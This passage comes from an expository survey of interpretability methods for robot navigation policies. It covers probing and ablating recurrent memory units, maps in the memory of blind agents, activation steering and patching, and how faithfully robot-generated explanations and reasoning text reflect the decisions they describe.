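Here h_i is the value of memory unit i, w_ai is its weight for action a, and b_a is a constant. If unit 7 is 1 beside a green wall and 0 elsewhere, its value shows whether the robot is beside a green wall. But if the unit has the same weight for every action, a green wall changes all the scores equally, so the action probabilities stay the same. The unit could still affect later actions, because the GRU computes its next state from the current one. The developer therefore has to change the unit's value and see what the robot does.

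A probe, a small model that reads a concept from internal activity, can show only what the memory contains. To find out what the robot uses, a researcher can switch units off (ablation) or push their activity in a chosen direction while the robot runs (steering). Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) make the same distinction in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, a study of robot arms: linear probes identify information that can be decoded, but establishing that it is causally relevant takes an intervention.

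### Reading 512 memory units

Dwivedi and colleagues did both with the GRU agents described at the start. They call their method iSEE, and it has six steps:

1. A person steers the simulated robot through a set of rooms.
2. The researchers force every agent along these routes and record its 512 memory values at each step, together with facts from the simulator.
3. For each kind of fact, they train a probe to predict it from the memory values.
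4. They test the probe on routes through other rooms.
5. They use Shapley values to rank the units by how much each contributes to the probe's predictions.
6. They switch off the top-ranked units and let the agent navigate by itself.

The second step takes little work because the simulator already has the exact position of every object. The facts included the distance and direction to the target, whether the target was visible, how far the agent was from its starting point and whether it had been at its current spot before. The researchers also checked which surrounding places the agent could reach, at three distances and every 30 degrees.

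A person chose the routes because capable agents rarely bump into things or return to a place they have already searched, which would leave few examples of either for a probe to learn from. The person covered 59 training and 42 validation episodes of about 470 to 480 steps, with deliberate collisions and repeated visits. All the networks received the same images, so they can be compared. However, the probes read the memory of an agent on a route it would not have chosen, and its memory might look different on its own routes.

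Each probe adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A tree might test whether unit 10 is above 0.2 and then whether unit 477 is below 0.1. Such a probe can find a concept that the memory stores nonlinearly, whereas a linear probe can only use a weighted sum of the units.

Two of the four trained agents performed ObjectNav, and the other two performed PointNav. In each pair, one agent had a fixed image encoder pretrained on photographs, and the other had a small encoder that learned along with the agent. Each trained agent had an untrained counterpart with a randomly initialized GRU.

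The ObjectNav agent with the pretrained encoder found its target in 45.8% of episodes, and the other ObjectNav agent did so in 12.4%. The probes also worked best on the agent with the pretrained encoder. Their predictions of whether the spot straight ahead was reachable had a correlation of 0.45 with the truth. Given one reachable and one blocked spot, the probe would rank them correctly 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell for spots to the side and was lowest behind the agent. Information about the target and about places already visited was easier to read from this agent than from the untrained networks, so it must have come from training. Distance from the starting point was no easier to read from this agent than from the untrained networks.

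Individual units seemed to have recognisable roles. Unit 10 tended to be high when the target was visible. In one episode with a bowl as the target, the unit's value was negative when the bowl was 3 m away and positive at 1 m. Unit 402 was high when something blocked the way ahead. But Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the Shapley values behind this ranking explain the probe's predictions, not the agent's actions, and they went on to switch the units off.

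### Switching units off

The researchers switched off a unit by fixing it at its average value over the training episodes. The unit then no longer reacts to anything, but its value is less unusual than an arbitrary number would be.

Removing only ten of the units that best predicted target visibility greatly reduced the ObjectNav agent's SPL, more than removing 50 random units did. Removing more of the predictive units began to lower the success rate too. Apparently, the agent at first took longer to find the target and then, with more units removed, failed to find it. This is good evidence that the agent uses these units. Removing many units at once also puts the network in an unfamiliar state, just as a grey rectangle does to an image, but that alone can't explain the drop, because removing 50 random units did hardly any harm.

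A random set of 50 units contains, on average, one of the ten top-ranked target units, so losing one of them probably matters little. The agent may store target visibility in several units. A developer who switched off only unit 10 and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the robot doesn't use target visibility.

Removing the reachability units lowered SPL, though by less than removing the target units did, but raised the success rate. The agent found more of its targets but took longer routes, and Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that it explored more. A developer who only checks whether success falls will miss units whose removal raises it. Looking at how the routes changed, as well as at the score, would help her understand what a unit does.

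### What untrained networks can "know"

In PointNav, the probes predicted reachability well in every direction, including behind the agent. They also worked on networks that had never been trained on the task, so their accuracy is not strong evidence of what the agent had learned.

A GRU with random weights still mixes its inputs into 512 numbers, and different inputs usually produce different numbers, so a flexible probe can often recover the inputs. The PointNav agents receive the distance and direction to the goal at each step, and these were the main source of the information the probes recovered. When the researchers replaced the images with zeros and kept the coordinates, the probes were best at predicting whether the space behind the agent was free. One likely reason is that if the distance to the goal has just changed, the agent has moved, and the place it came from must be reachable.

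With the coordinates replaced by noise and the images kept, the probes now did better for places in view than for places behind the agent, as in ObjectNav. Training on PointNav brought no improvement with the pretrained encoder, so features learned from ordinary photographs were already sufficient. But with the small encoder, the trained network predicted the space straight ahead better than the untrained one.

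For the fridge robot, a probe that reads wall colour from the memory with 95% accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself that the robot uses the colour. The colour is in the camera image, and some trace of it will probably reach the memory of any network. The developer should run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If it gets 94% there, training contributed almost nothing to the probe's accuracy. The robot may still use wall colour, though, because a trained agent can use information that an untrained one would also have carried.

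### Six units with two meanings

A probe of the trained PointNav agents' units could predict how far the agents were from their starting point. To test whether the agent with the small encoder used this information, Dwivedi and colleagues removed the 50 units that contributed most to the probe's predictions. SPL and success fell almost to zero, and the episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Removing 50 random units, or 50 units that contributed to predicting reachability, had almost no effect.

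Six of the 50 units that track how far the agent has come were also among the top 50 for the distance to the target, and removing only those six also caused a drastic drop in performance. The drop after removing all 50 may therefore come from losing information about the distance to the target, so it does not show that the agent navigates by keeping track of how far it has come.

The probe may have used such units to calculate the agent's distance from the start. If an agent starts 8 m from the goal, walks straight towards it and is now 3 m away, it must be 5 m from the start. A probe can calculate this by subtracting the current distance to the goal from a constant 8 m, even if no unit represents the 5 m. Many of the top-ranked units did have nearly constant values throughout an episode, and Dwivedi and colleagues suspect that the probe combined them with a unit for the target.

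The overlap of six units is close to what chance would produce, since two random sets of 50 units out of 512 share about five (50 × 50/512). A random 50 would also include about five of the top 50 target-distance units, and removing those did no visible harm. It therefore matters which units the two sets share, and a few units seem to carry most of the distance to the target. Removing the other 44 start-distance units while keeping the six shared ones would directly test whether the agent needs the distance from its start.

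A label such as "distance from the start" reflects what the researcher chose to probe for. The policy may use the same unit for something else, and ablating the unit removes all the information it carries, not just the labelled quantity.

### Maps in the memories of blind agents

The agents in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* had no camera. Wijmans and colleagues gave them the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, and trained them on PointNav in scanned houses. In new houses, these agents reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, about as often as an agent with a depth camera (94.0%), but by less direct routes (an SPL of 62.9 against 83.0, on a scale of 100). They mostly followed walls. Since such an agent can learn about the house only by moving and bumping into things, any information it has about the layout must be in its memory.

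The first probe was trained to detect collisions. The agent has no bump sensor, but if it tries to go forward and its position barely changes, it has probably hit something. The linear probe detected collisions with 98% accuracy, and ten of the 3,072 memory values were enough for 96%. The study compares the 98% with random guessing, which gets 50%. An untrained network would have been a harder baseline to beat, since the change in position is available in the input. Collisions were hard to detect from the memory of the ObjectNav agents of Dwivedi and colleagues. This may be because a blind agent has more use for information about collisions, but the two studies also trained their probes on different routes.

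To find out how far back the memory reaches, the researchers limited it to the last k steps by restarting the network from an empty state and feeding it only the observations from those steps. With one step, the agents almost never succeeded. Performance kept improving until k reached about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 m on average. Agents trained with a limit of 256 steps also did worse than agents without a limit, so being unused to a shortened memory doesn't fully explain the drop in performance. Because the researchers intervened on the agent itself, the experiment shows that the agent uses old information, though not what that information is.

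In one experiment, an agent found its way from a starting point to a goal, mostly along walls. The researchers then copied its final memory into a second agent and gave that agent the same start and goal. The second agent took shortcuts where the first had made detours, and its SPL was 85.0, compared with 62.9 for the first. The memory was equally useful for the way back.

Two control groups of second agents show how much of this gain came from the memory's contents. One group received an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an untrained network that had been led along the same path. Agents given the trained agent's memory scored 13 points higher than either group. Agents with an empty memory must therefore have scored about 72, so roughly nine of the 22 points have some other cause. The remaining 13-point gain is still large. Because the untrained network's memory was no better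 than an empty one, this knowledge comes from training, unlike the reachability found in PointNav networks.

The second agent had learned to use transplanted memories, so its success shows that they contain information useful for navigation. It doesn't show that the first agent used that information. A probe has the same limitation, but the second agent, unlike a probe, has to turn the information into a route.

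Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, limited to places within 2.5 m of where the agent had been. They scored each drawing by dividing the area it shared with the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for an untrained agent's memory. If the two plans cover equal areas, a score of 32.5% means that about half of each overlaps the other. Some of that overlap comes from what the drawing network had learned about houses. For example, when an agent had walked along one wall, the network would add a parallel wall to make a corridor. The researchers therefore describe the memory as necessary for these plans but not sufficient.

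The memory is also incomplete. Another probe predicted where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier, and its errors were larger for detours that looped back on themselves. Forgetting such loops might partly explain why the second agent skipped them.

The researchers repeated the floor-plan test on agents with a depth camera and found no convincing evidence of maps. They suspect that a camera allows easier solutions, so the agent never has to learn to build a map. The test result may be the most relevant one for the fridge robot, since it means we can't assume that a robot with a camera has a floor plan in its memory just because it finds its way around.

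### Redirecting a maze-solving network

If researchers understand what some of a network's activity represents, they should be able to change that activity and predict what the agent will do. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried this on an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. The agent sees the whole maze from above at every step, so its task is very different from searching a house with a forward-facing camera.

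In training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner, and the agent learned to head there. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. Always predicting that it would go to the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time.

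About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each with a 16 × 16 grid of values. By looking at these grids, the researchers found 11 channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. To test this reading, they replaced the values of the 11 channels while the network processed one maze with the values from another maze. If the channels carry only the cheese's position, the swap should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the most likely action at the dividing point in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40% when it was somewhere else. So the channels mainly carry the cheese's position, but also a little other information.

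They then set one of the layer's 32,768 values, in one channel, to +5.5. The agent often went to the part of the maze corresponding to that value and ignored the real cheese. A developer would find this far more convincing than a map of bright pixels, because she could predict where the agent would go.

But the control was incomplete. Mini and colleagues calculated a kind of average probability that the agent would take each step on the direct path to a square. In mazes of 13 × 13 squares, it was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. The chance of completing a whole path is much lower. If every step has a probability of 0.647, an agent completes a ten-step path without deviating only 1.3% of the time. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it that the researchers hadn't found. Squares far from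 the path to the top-right corner were also harder to target.

The researchers also made a "cheese vector" by running the network on the same maze with and without the cheese and taking the difference in activity. Subtracting this vector during a run made the agent largely ignore the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had no effect. So a developer who has found a vector that makes her robot seek green walls can't assume that subtracting it will make the robot stop seeking them.

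### Steering a vision-language model

Makowski and colleagues applied two forms of steering to VLMs that follow written routes. The first uses the fact that certain layers of a VLM produce their output as a sum of fixed vectors:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_l=\sum_{j} z_{l,j}\,v_{l,j}$$

Neuron j of layer l computes a number z from the current input and adds a fixed vector v, scaled by z, to the sum. The researchers compared each v with the output layer's word vectors, as TAM does with image patches. If "left" was among the 20 words that best matched v, they counted the neuron as a "left" neuron.

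The researchers examined DualVLN, whose VLM learned to output arrows and similar symbols instead of direction words. After this training, the VLM still had neurons for the words "forward", "left" and "right", in similar numbers to the original model, Qwen2.5-VL. To test whether these neurons still had any effect, the researchers fixed the activations of the neurons for one direction at 10 and those for the opposing direction at −10, then counted the robot's movements.

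| Change in the robot's movements | "left" neurons raised, "right" lowered | "forward" neurons raised, "turn" lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Left turns | +7.8% | −19.3% |
| Right turns | −3.0% | −0.8% |
| Forward moves | +0.8% | +3.2% |

All the relevant changes have the expected sign, which is remarkable because a separate network generates DualVLN's movements and its output does not include these words. But the test covered five episodes, and most of the changes are small. Makowski and colleagues also give no figures for fixing random neurons at the same values, and a change this large might disturb the turns whichever neurons it is applied to. The iSEE results would have been much harder to interpret without a similar comparison with random units.

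The second form of steering works like the cheese vector, but averages over many examples:

$$d=m_{\text{with}}-m_{\text{without}},\qquad h_{\text{steered}}=h+\alpha\,d$$

Here h is the internal state at the chosen layer. m_with is the average state at that layer when the model shows the desired behaviour, and m_without is the average when it doesn't. Their difference, d = m_with − m_without, gives the direction of the push, and α gives its strength. If the average states are (2, 1) and (0, 1), d is (2, 0). With α = 0.5, a state of (0.3, 0.8) becomes (1.3, 0.8).

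The behaviour was explicit reasoning. The AwareVLN policy sometimes writes out a line of reasoning before it acts and sometimes outputs an action directly. It wrote out reasoning in 12% of calls with its usual camera, but in 3% with a fisheye camera mounted lower down, like the one on the researchers' real robot. The researchers then added the vector in one layer as the model produced its first output token, and tested the effect in 306 situations with the fisheye camera.

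| Strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, vector from examples | 20% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
| Reasoning, random vector | 3.0% | 2.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |

This experiment does have a random control, and the contrast is very clear. The network could still reason under the new camera, and the vector could trigger that reasoning. But the stronger settings do more than undo the camera's effect, since they raise the rate of reasoning to 100%, far above this model's normal 12%. The table also counts only how often the model reasons, not whether it then picks better actions.

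### Steering a real robot after it has failed

In more than 40 trials on a real robot, with 12 instructions in 8 scenes, AwareVLN succeeded 37.2% of the time without steering and 74.4% with steering.

Both figures come from the same trials. Each trial began with the unsteered policy. If an operator saw that the robot had committed to a wrong choice or was stuck in a loop, the researchers switched on the steering with α = 3, and the robot continued. Trials that had already succeeded without steering counted as successes in both figures, so the second figure could not have been lower than the first, even if the steering had been useless.

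The percentages fit 43 trials, of which 16 succeeded unaided and 27 failed. With steering, 16 of the 27 then succeeded, which matches the 59.3% recovery rate that Makowski and colleagues report. We can't tell how much of this recovery is due to the vector, because the researchers report no retries without steering or with a random vector. If unsteered second attempts had succeeded as often as first attempts, ten of the 27 would have recovered, bringing the overall success rate to 60.5%.

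That is probably too generous to the unsteered policy, since a robot going round in a loop may well continue, and these were the harder trials. The true figure for unsteered retries could be anywhere from none to more than ten. Encouragingly, a vector computed in simulation, with a different camera, had some visible use in a real building. But the doubling of the success rate reflects the combined effect of steering, a second chance and an operator who recognises failures.

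A fairer test would randomize whether steering is switched on after each failure. Another useful test would supply the first token of the reasoning directly, without editing the internal state. If that worked as well as steering, the benefit would come from the reasoning, and the vector would be just one way of starting it.

### Robot arms: small internal changes with large effects

Researchers have studied the internals of robot-arm policies in more detail than those of navigation policies. The results may not apply to a robot that searches a house, but the methods would.

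Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two arm policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with a method called activation patching. They run the policy once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one, such as "right" in place of "left". Then they repeat the altered run, but at one layer they insert the activity from the correct run:

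$$\mathrm{effect}(\ell)=\mathcal M\big(a_\ell\leftarrow a_\ell^{\text{clean}}\big)-\mathcal M\big(a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)$$

a_ℓ is the activity at layer ℓ, and M measures the error of the predicted movement against a recorded demonstration. Suppose the error is 0.30 with the altered instruction and falls to 0.10 when they restore layer 3. The effect is −0.20, and layer 3 must carry much of the information that the altered word had spoiled. This is the same idea as swapping the cheese channels between mazes.

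On 10,000 recorded moments, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects. Replacing an object's name with something that wasn't in the scene had surprisingly little effect. For GR00T, it made about as much difference as replacing the name with a synonym. The arms may be using the image to select which object to handle, which would be easy in this benchmark because its scenes are constrained.

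The researchers also measured how much each alteration changed the overall pattern of internal activity. In GR00T, reversing a direction barely changed the pattern but had a large effect on the movement. They suspect that the network represents "left" and "right" very similarly, and that the part that generates movements is highly sensitive to the small difference. So if a developer finds that her robot's memory is almost identical beside green and white walls, she can't conclude that the colour doesn't matter. Dwivedi and colleagues found the opposite case, information that was easy to read but made no difference.

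Patching requires a separate run for every layer and position, so people often estimate its effects from gradients. The estimate is

$$\big(a_\ell^{\text{clean}}-a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}\big)^{\top}\nabla_{a_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}}\mathcal M$$

and needs only two runs forward and one back. For GR00T, the correlation between the estimates and the true effects was 0.946. For π0.5, it was 0.089, or practically nothing, and for reversed directions the estimate even had the wrong sign. A gradient describes only very small changes, which is also why it missed the blurred kitchen tiles. Since nothing about a model reveals beforehand which case applies, a developer who uses the shortcut has to check at least some layers with real patching.

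Researchers still dispute how much these arms depend on language. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, Grant and colleagues found that trained arm policies work almost entirely by vision. When the researchers gave the arms an empty instruction but inserted the visual activity from a normal run, the arms behaved nearly as before. Wulff and Cangelosi think the two findings are compatible, because a policy can react internally to a changed word and still complete its task from the images. Their own tests used recorded data and never let the arm act, so the tests can't show whether swapping "left" and "right" would have sent it to the wrong plate.

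## Reasons a robot states or displays to people

Suppose the fridge robot tells a visitor in the hallway, "I'm turning left because the kitchen is probably there." A robot can produce this sentence in three ways, and each can fail at a different point.

A program can take the reason for a robot's choice directly from the decision process by putting the numbers that determined the choice into words. A language model can compose a reason after the robot has chosen, for instance from the camera image. Or the policy can generate reasoning text before it picks the action, so that the text may influence the choice.

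### Turning a planner's votes into sentences

The robot in *WHY* first applies a few fixed rules. If the target is in plain view, the robot heads for it, and if there is no room to move forward, it waits. In these cases, the explanation is a ready-made sentence. Otherwise, the robot's advisors rate the actions that the rules allow from 0 to 10, each using a single criterion, such as getting closer to the target. The robot then adds up the ratings to choose an action.

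In the worked example, four advisors rate four actions.

| Advisor | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Support for action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (get close to the target) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom (keep away from obstacles) | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey (use well-travelled places) | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer (go somewhere unfamiliar) | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
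| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

Action 4, a forward move of 1.6 m, wins by one point. To explain it, the program calculates how strongly each advisor favours the chosen action compared with the other actions:

$$t_{ik}=\frac{c_{ik}-\bar c_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here c_ik is advisor i's rating of action k, and c̄ᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of all its ratings. The program leaves out advisors whose support is between −0.75 and 0.75. It translates support from 0.75 to 1.5 as "want" and higher support as "really want". It translates opposition as "don't want" or "really don't want". The resulting sentence begins "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been" and gives "I want to get close to our target" as the reason for moving forward.

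Both clauses describe the votes accurately, and Greedy was decisive, since without its ratings action 3 would have won by 20 points to 12. But the sentence omits ElbowRoom, whose support of 0.71 is just below the threshold. Without ElbowRoom, actions 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points, and the robot breaks ties at random.

The wording can also exaggerate how strongly an advisor favours an action. An advisor that rated the four actions 5, 5, 5 and 6 would have a support of 1.5 for action 4, slightly more than Greedy's, although it favours that action by only one point and Greedy favours it by at least nine. The formula compares an advisor's rating of an action with its ratings of the others, but the robot's choice depends on the raw totals. Even when a developer takes reasons from the decision process itself, summarising them can distort them.

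The visitor can also ask why the robot did not take another action, such as action 2. The program then mentions only the advisors whose support for action 2 and for the chosen action differs by more than 1. The answer is that action 2 would have led somewhere new, but that the robot felt "slightly more strongly" about getting closer to the target.

The program answers a third question, how sure the robot is, partly from a measure of agreement among the advisors, G = 2q(1 − q), where q is the action's total divided by the highest possible total. In the example, q is 22/40 and G is 0.495, which the program translates as "My reasons conflict". That phrase is fair here, but G depends only on the total, so four advisors that all rated an action 5 would get G = 0.5 and the same phrase despite agreeing perfectly. The paper reports that the advisors disagreed on 67% of the decisions they voted on,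 but this figure is the share of those decisions with an average rating between about 3.4 and 6.6.

The researchers tested the system in simulation, on an office floor of 60 by 90 m with 230 destinations. The robot made 107,902 decisions, 79% of them by vote, and an explanation took 2.5 milliseconds on average. Its answers to "Why did you do that?" had 31,910 different wordings, at about the reading level of an American sixth-grader, but no visitor heard them. The researchers set the thresholds for "want" and "really want" themselves after reviewing thousands of decisions, and planned to test these thresholds on people later.

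### Choosing between two unexplored areas

A robot that searches with an explicit map can explain itself in the same way. Suppose the fridge robot has two unexplored areas to choose from. A dining area is 3 m away and has a 0.3 probability of containing a fridge. A tiled doorway is 8 m away and has a 0.6 probability of a fridge behind it. The planner divides probability by distance, which gives 0.3/3 = 0.100 for the dining area and 0.6/8 = 0.075 for the doorway, so the robot goes to the dining area.

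A program can turn these numbers into "I'm checking the dining area first because it's close. The fridge is more likely to be behind the tiled doorway, but that's 5 m further." A visitor who watched the robot without hearing this would probably assume, wrongly, that it expected to find the fridge in the dining area.

The developer can also work out that the robot would have gone to the doorway if the dining area had been more than 4 m away or if its probability had been below 0.225. She can check both claims by changing the numbers and rerunning the planner.

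But the sentence doesn't explain where the 0.3 came from. A scene graph, which stores rooms and objects as points joined by relations such as "in" or "next to", can help. If a fixed rule assigns 0.3 to any area with a dining table, the robot can truthfully add "because I saw a dining table". If a language model reads the whole graph and returns 0.3, the graph shows what information the model had, but not which part it used. To test whether the table mattered, the developer could delete it from the graph and ask again. If the answer stays at 0.3, the table wasn't the reason.

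A reason can also accurately explain the robot's action even if it is wrong about the room. For example, the robot may have gone to a desk because its object detector mistook it for a dining table. This is useful to know after a failed search. According to *Immersive Explainability* (de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Das and Chernova used scene graphs to explain a robot's failures by picking out the relevant spatial relations and properties of objects.

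### Sentences composed after the choice

*WHY* proposes that its advisors could run alongside a completely different controller and supply reasons for that controller's actions. The sentences would look the same as before, but the advisors' votes would have played no part in choosing the action. "I want to get close to our target" would then be a possible reason for the action, but perhaps not the controller's.

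*Trust Through Transparency* (Sotomi, Kodi and Arab, 2025) describes a system whose explanations have even less connection to the robot's choice. One network writes a caption for the camera image. Another produces a Grad-CAM heatmap, and a program briefly summarizes how much of the image the heatmap highlights. GPT-3.5 Turbo then receives the caption and the summary, with instructions to write one sentence that starts with "I see" and to "end with a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice".

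The prompt doesn't include the robot's planned path, and the heatmap doesn't show it either, because it shows what influenced an image network's output, not the planner's. The robot composes a sentence when it has detected a possible conflict with people and is about to change its path, so a vague ending such as "I'll find another way" would usually be true. A specific ending such as "I'll pass on the left" would be true only by chance.

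The sentences were also late. In 88 measurements, the text appeared 6 to 51 seconds after the module started, with an average of about 20 seconds. In the autonomous test runs with explanations, the robot covered 5.8 m in 22.6 seconds, so it would have travelled about 5 m in 20 seconds. A sentence about a person in the doorway could easily appear after the robot had passed the doorway. Sotomi and colleagues ran the system on a small, cheap computer and expect better hardware to reduce the delay to less than five seconds.

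In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, Young, Lian and colleagues (2026) gave a language model much better information. Their four-legged robot guides blind people along a hallway. Every two or three seconds, Claude Haiku 4.5 receives a list of detected objects with their distances and positions, and the planner's route in segments such as "turn left". The prompt limits the answer to eight words, for example "Chair on left, moving right".

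The two systems differ in which sentences they have grounds for.

| Sentence | Caption and heatmap (Sotomi and colleagues) | Objects and route (Young and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| "There's a chair on the left." | false if the caption is wrong | false if the detector is wrong |
| "I'm moving right." | a guess | false if the model misreads the route or the route changes |
| "I'm moving right because of the chair." | a guess | a guess, even if both facts are true |

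The last row applies to both systems because neither prompt contains the planner's reason. The guide robot's prompt includes the chair on the left and the route's bend to the right, but not whether the planner was avoiding the chair or just following the hallway round a corner. "Chair on left, moving right" doesn't state that the chair caused the turn, but a listener will probably infer it. A developer could test whether it did by deleting the chair from the planner's obstacle map and checking whether the route still bends, as Halilović and Krivić did with the rubbish bin in the doorway.

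Even the second row caused a problem in practice, because the robot sometimes announced a turn when there was none ahead. This is possibly because the prompt contains both the whole route and the next few metres, so the model could mistake a distant turn for a close one. For comparison, Young and colleagues also tested a version without the route. One of its sentences was "Chairs detected left side, far away. Continue forward safely," although the model had no route from which to conclude that the way forward was safe.

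A developer can also base explanations composed after the fact on the agent's past behaviour. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, train a decision tree to copy an agent's actions, then give a language model the branch that applies to the current situation. In one of their grid worlds, an engineer clears rubble and a medic rescues victims. If the branch for the engineer's move only checks for unexplored rooms, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring, even with rubble in view.

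The researchers had written the agents' rules, so they knew the right answers. The hardest cases were those in which exploring and rescuing would lead to the same move. For agents that explored first, GPT-4 named the correct strategy in 90% of 20 such cases when it was given the branch. It never did when it was given a list of past situations and actions instead, or neither. But the branch could also mislead GPT-4. When agents put rescue first and were pursuing a short-term goal, it predicted their next action correctly in 40% of cases with the branch and 75% with the list.

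These sentences describe the tree, and a tree can copy an agent's actions while using different cues. The 82 taxi networks of Gross and colleagues behaved identically but ranked their inputs differently. If every kitchen in the training homes had both tiles and green walls, a tree that checks for tiles would perfectly copy a fridge robot that follows the walls. The robot would then wrongly explain its turn by the tiles.

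### Reasoning text before the action

A policy built on a VLM can generate its reasoning first. Taioli, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VISOR*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to search for objects from descriptions such as "cabinet with a mirror on top of it, in a bedroom". The model receives a panoramic image and a map seen from above. Letters in red circles mark the places it can go to next. Its output has three parts:

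1. "think", a detailed discussion of the letters and what lies behind each one
2. "think summary", a sentence or two with the main reason
3. "action", one letter or the command to stop

An ordinary planner then takes the robot to the chosen place, and the model starts again with a new image.

Most of what the model learned about giving reasons came from 36,170 examples. For each one, a simulator calculated which place was closest to the target by walking distance. GPT-4o received this answer along with the images and wrote reasoning that led to it, with instructions not to mention that it had been given the answer. In one example, the target is a wardrobe to the right of a bed, and the reasoning given for choosing the letter F is that part of a bed is visible there. This reason is sensible, but GPT-4o had to justify F whatever the image showed, because the simulator had already selected F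 by distance.

VISOR itself generates its text before it has the answer, so the text isn't necessarily a justification after the fact. In a second stage of training, however, the researchers rewarded it for choosing correctly and using the three-part format, but not for stating the reason that led to its choice.

When the researchers first ran the second training stage, fewer than 5% of the examples called for a stop. The resulting model almost never stopped, yet its reasoning remained coherent. They solved this by using equal numbers of examples with and without a stop. A developer who had judged the first version by its text might have missed that it couldn't finish a search.

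Taioli and colleagues read the text to diagnose failures. In one case, the target was a mirror to the right of a lamp and below a drawer. The model found a mirror, wrote that it matched the description without checking for the lamp or the drawer, and stopped. In others, it described a living room as a kitchen, confused left and right, or discussed letters that weren't in the image. In another, it correctly located a refrigerator and moved towards it, but came so close that it no longer recognised it and went elsewhere. The model keeps no history, so it couldn't use its correct reasoning from the previous step.

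These texts are good evidence of what the model got wrong about the room, but weaker evidence of why it acted. The model generates the action last, with the text as part of its input, so the text can affect the action. However, the images are also part of the input, and they may have determined the choice of F before the model generated any text.

To test whether the stated reason affects the action, a researcher could edit the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. The summary usually names the chosen letter, so if she changed "F" to "C" there, the model would probably copy the C, which would show that the action follows the summary but not that the bed influenced the choice. A better test is to edit the description at the start of the reasoning, so that the bed is behind C and F leads to an empty hallway. If the model then chooses C in 80 of 100 cases, the stated reason matters,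 but if it still chooses F in 80, the reason has little effect. She would also need a control in which she only rephrases the description, because any edit might disturb the model. Taioli and colleagues don't report a test of this kind. Makowski and colleagues steered AwareVLN to reason more often, but this doesn't answer the question either, because it changes whether the model reasons and not what the reasoning contains.

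The researchers argue that reasoning helps the model cope with unfamiliar targets. On one benchmark, VISOR succeeded in 21.7% of searches for object categories it had seen in training, 19.8% for synonyms of those categories, and 22.0% for new categories. DAgRL, a policy without reasoning text, fell from 41.3% on familiar categories to 18.3% on new ones. But Uni-NaVid, which doesn't generate reasoning either, was nearly as steady as VISOR and succeeded much more often, at 41.3%, 43.9% and 39.5%. Uni-NaVid is a larger model and was trained on far more data. Both it and VISOR build on large pretrained models, which could explain their steady results even if the reasoning text didn't help. Comparing VISOR with the same model trained without the text would settle this.

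### Agents that describe their own movements

Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025), in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, trained agents to describe in words what they had just done or were about to do. They first trained a separate network on 10,819 human-written route instructions, so that it could turn a series of images and movements into a sentence such as "go past the chairs and wait near the couch". The navigating agent then learned to predict this network's sentences while also learning to navigate. Training minimised the sum

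$$\mathcal L_{\text{navigation}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{description}}$$

in which the second term measures how far the agent's words differ from the other network's.

Learning to describe their past movements helped the agents navigate. In ObjectNav, it raised the success rate from 17.9% to 26.7%, but only if the agent first trained on the descriptions alone. Without that stage, the rate fell to 12.8%. In a task where the agent looks for an object by its sound, success with familiar sounds rose from 31.6% to 37.4%. In VLN, where the agents already had an instruction in words, they hardly improved.

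The descriptions mostly report movements rather than reasons, which limits their value as explanations. Unlike VISOR's text, they don't come before the action. The network outputs an action and a description separately at each step, so editing the description wouldn't change the action. The network also learns to reproduce another network's account of the route, which would be the same whether the agent had followed the chairs or the colour of the walls.

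Kondoh and Kanezaki expected the descriptions to be more faithful because the agent uses many of the same weights for describing and for acting. That is reasonable, but sharing weights sometimes made the agent less successful at its task. In ObjectNav, sharing two layers of the part that produces the output lowered the success rate from 26.7% to 22.8%. In the sound task, sharing two of three layers worked well, but sharing all three lowered the success rate to 30.2%, below that of the agent that didn't describe anything. The researchers see a remaining trade-off between navigation and faithfulness.

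They also use the descriptions to explain failures. One agent stopped too far from a chair it was supposed to find, and its description ended with "wait near the couch". The researchers conclude that the agent thought it was close enough. However, route instructions often end by telling the reader where to wait, so the agent may have learned to end its descriptions that way. In this task, the program also picked words partly at random, with a setting that makes less likely words more common, so another run might have ended differently. Some descriptions mentioned stairs in hallways that had none, because hallways in the training data often had stairs.

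### What people gain

When a robot gives reasons for its actions, people may trust it more, or they may become better at predicting what it will do. A robot that announces "I'll go round you" in a confident voice could easily increase people's trust without improving their predictions.

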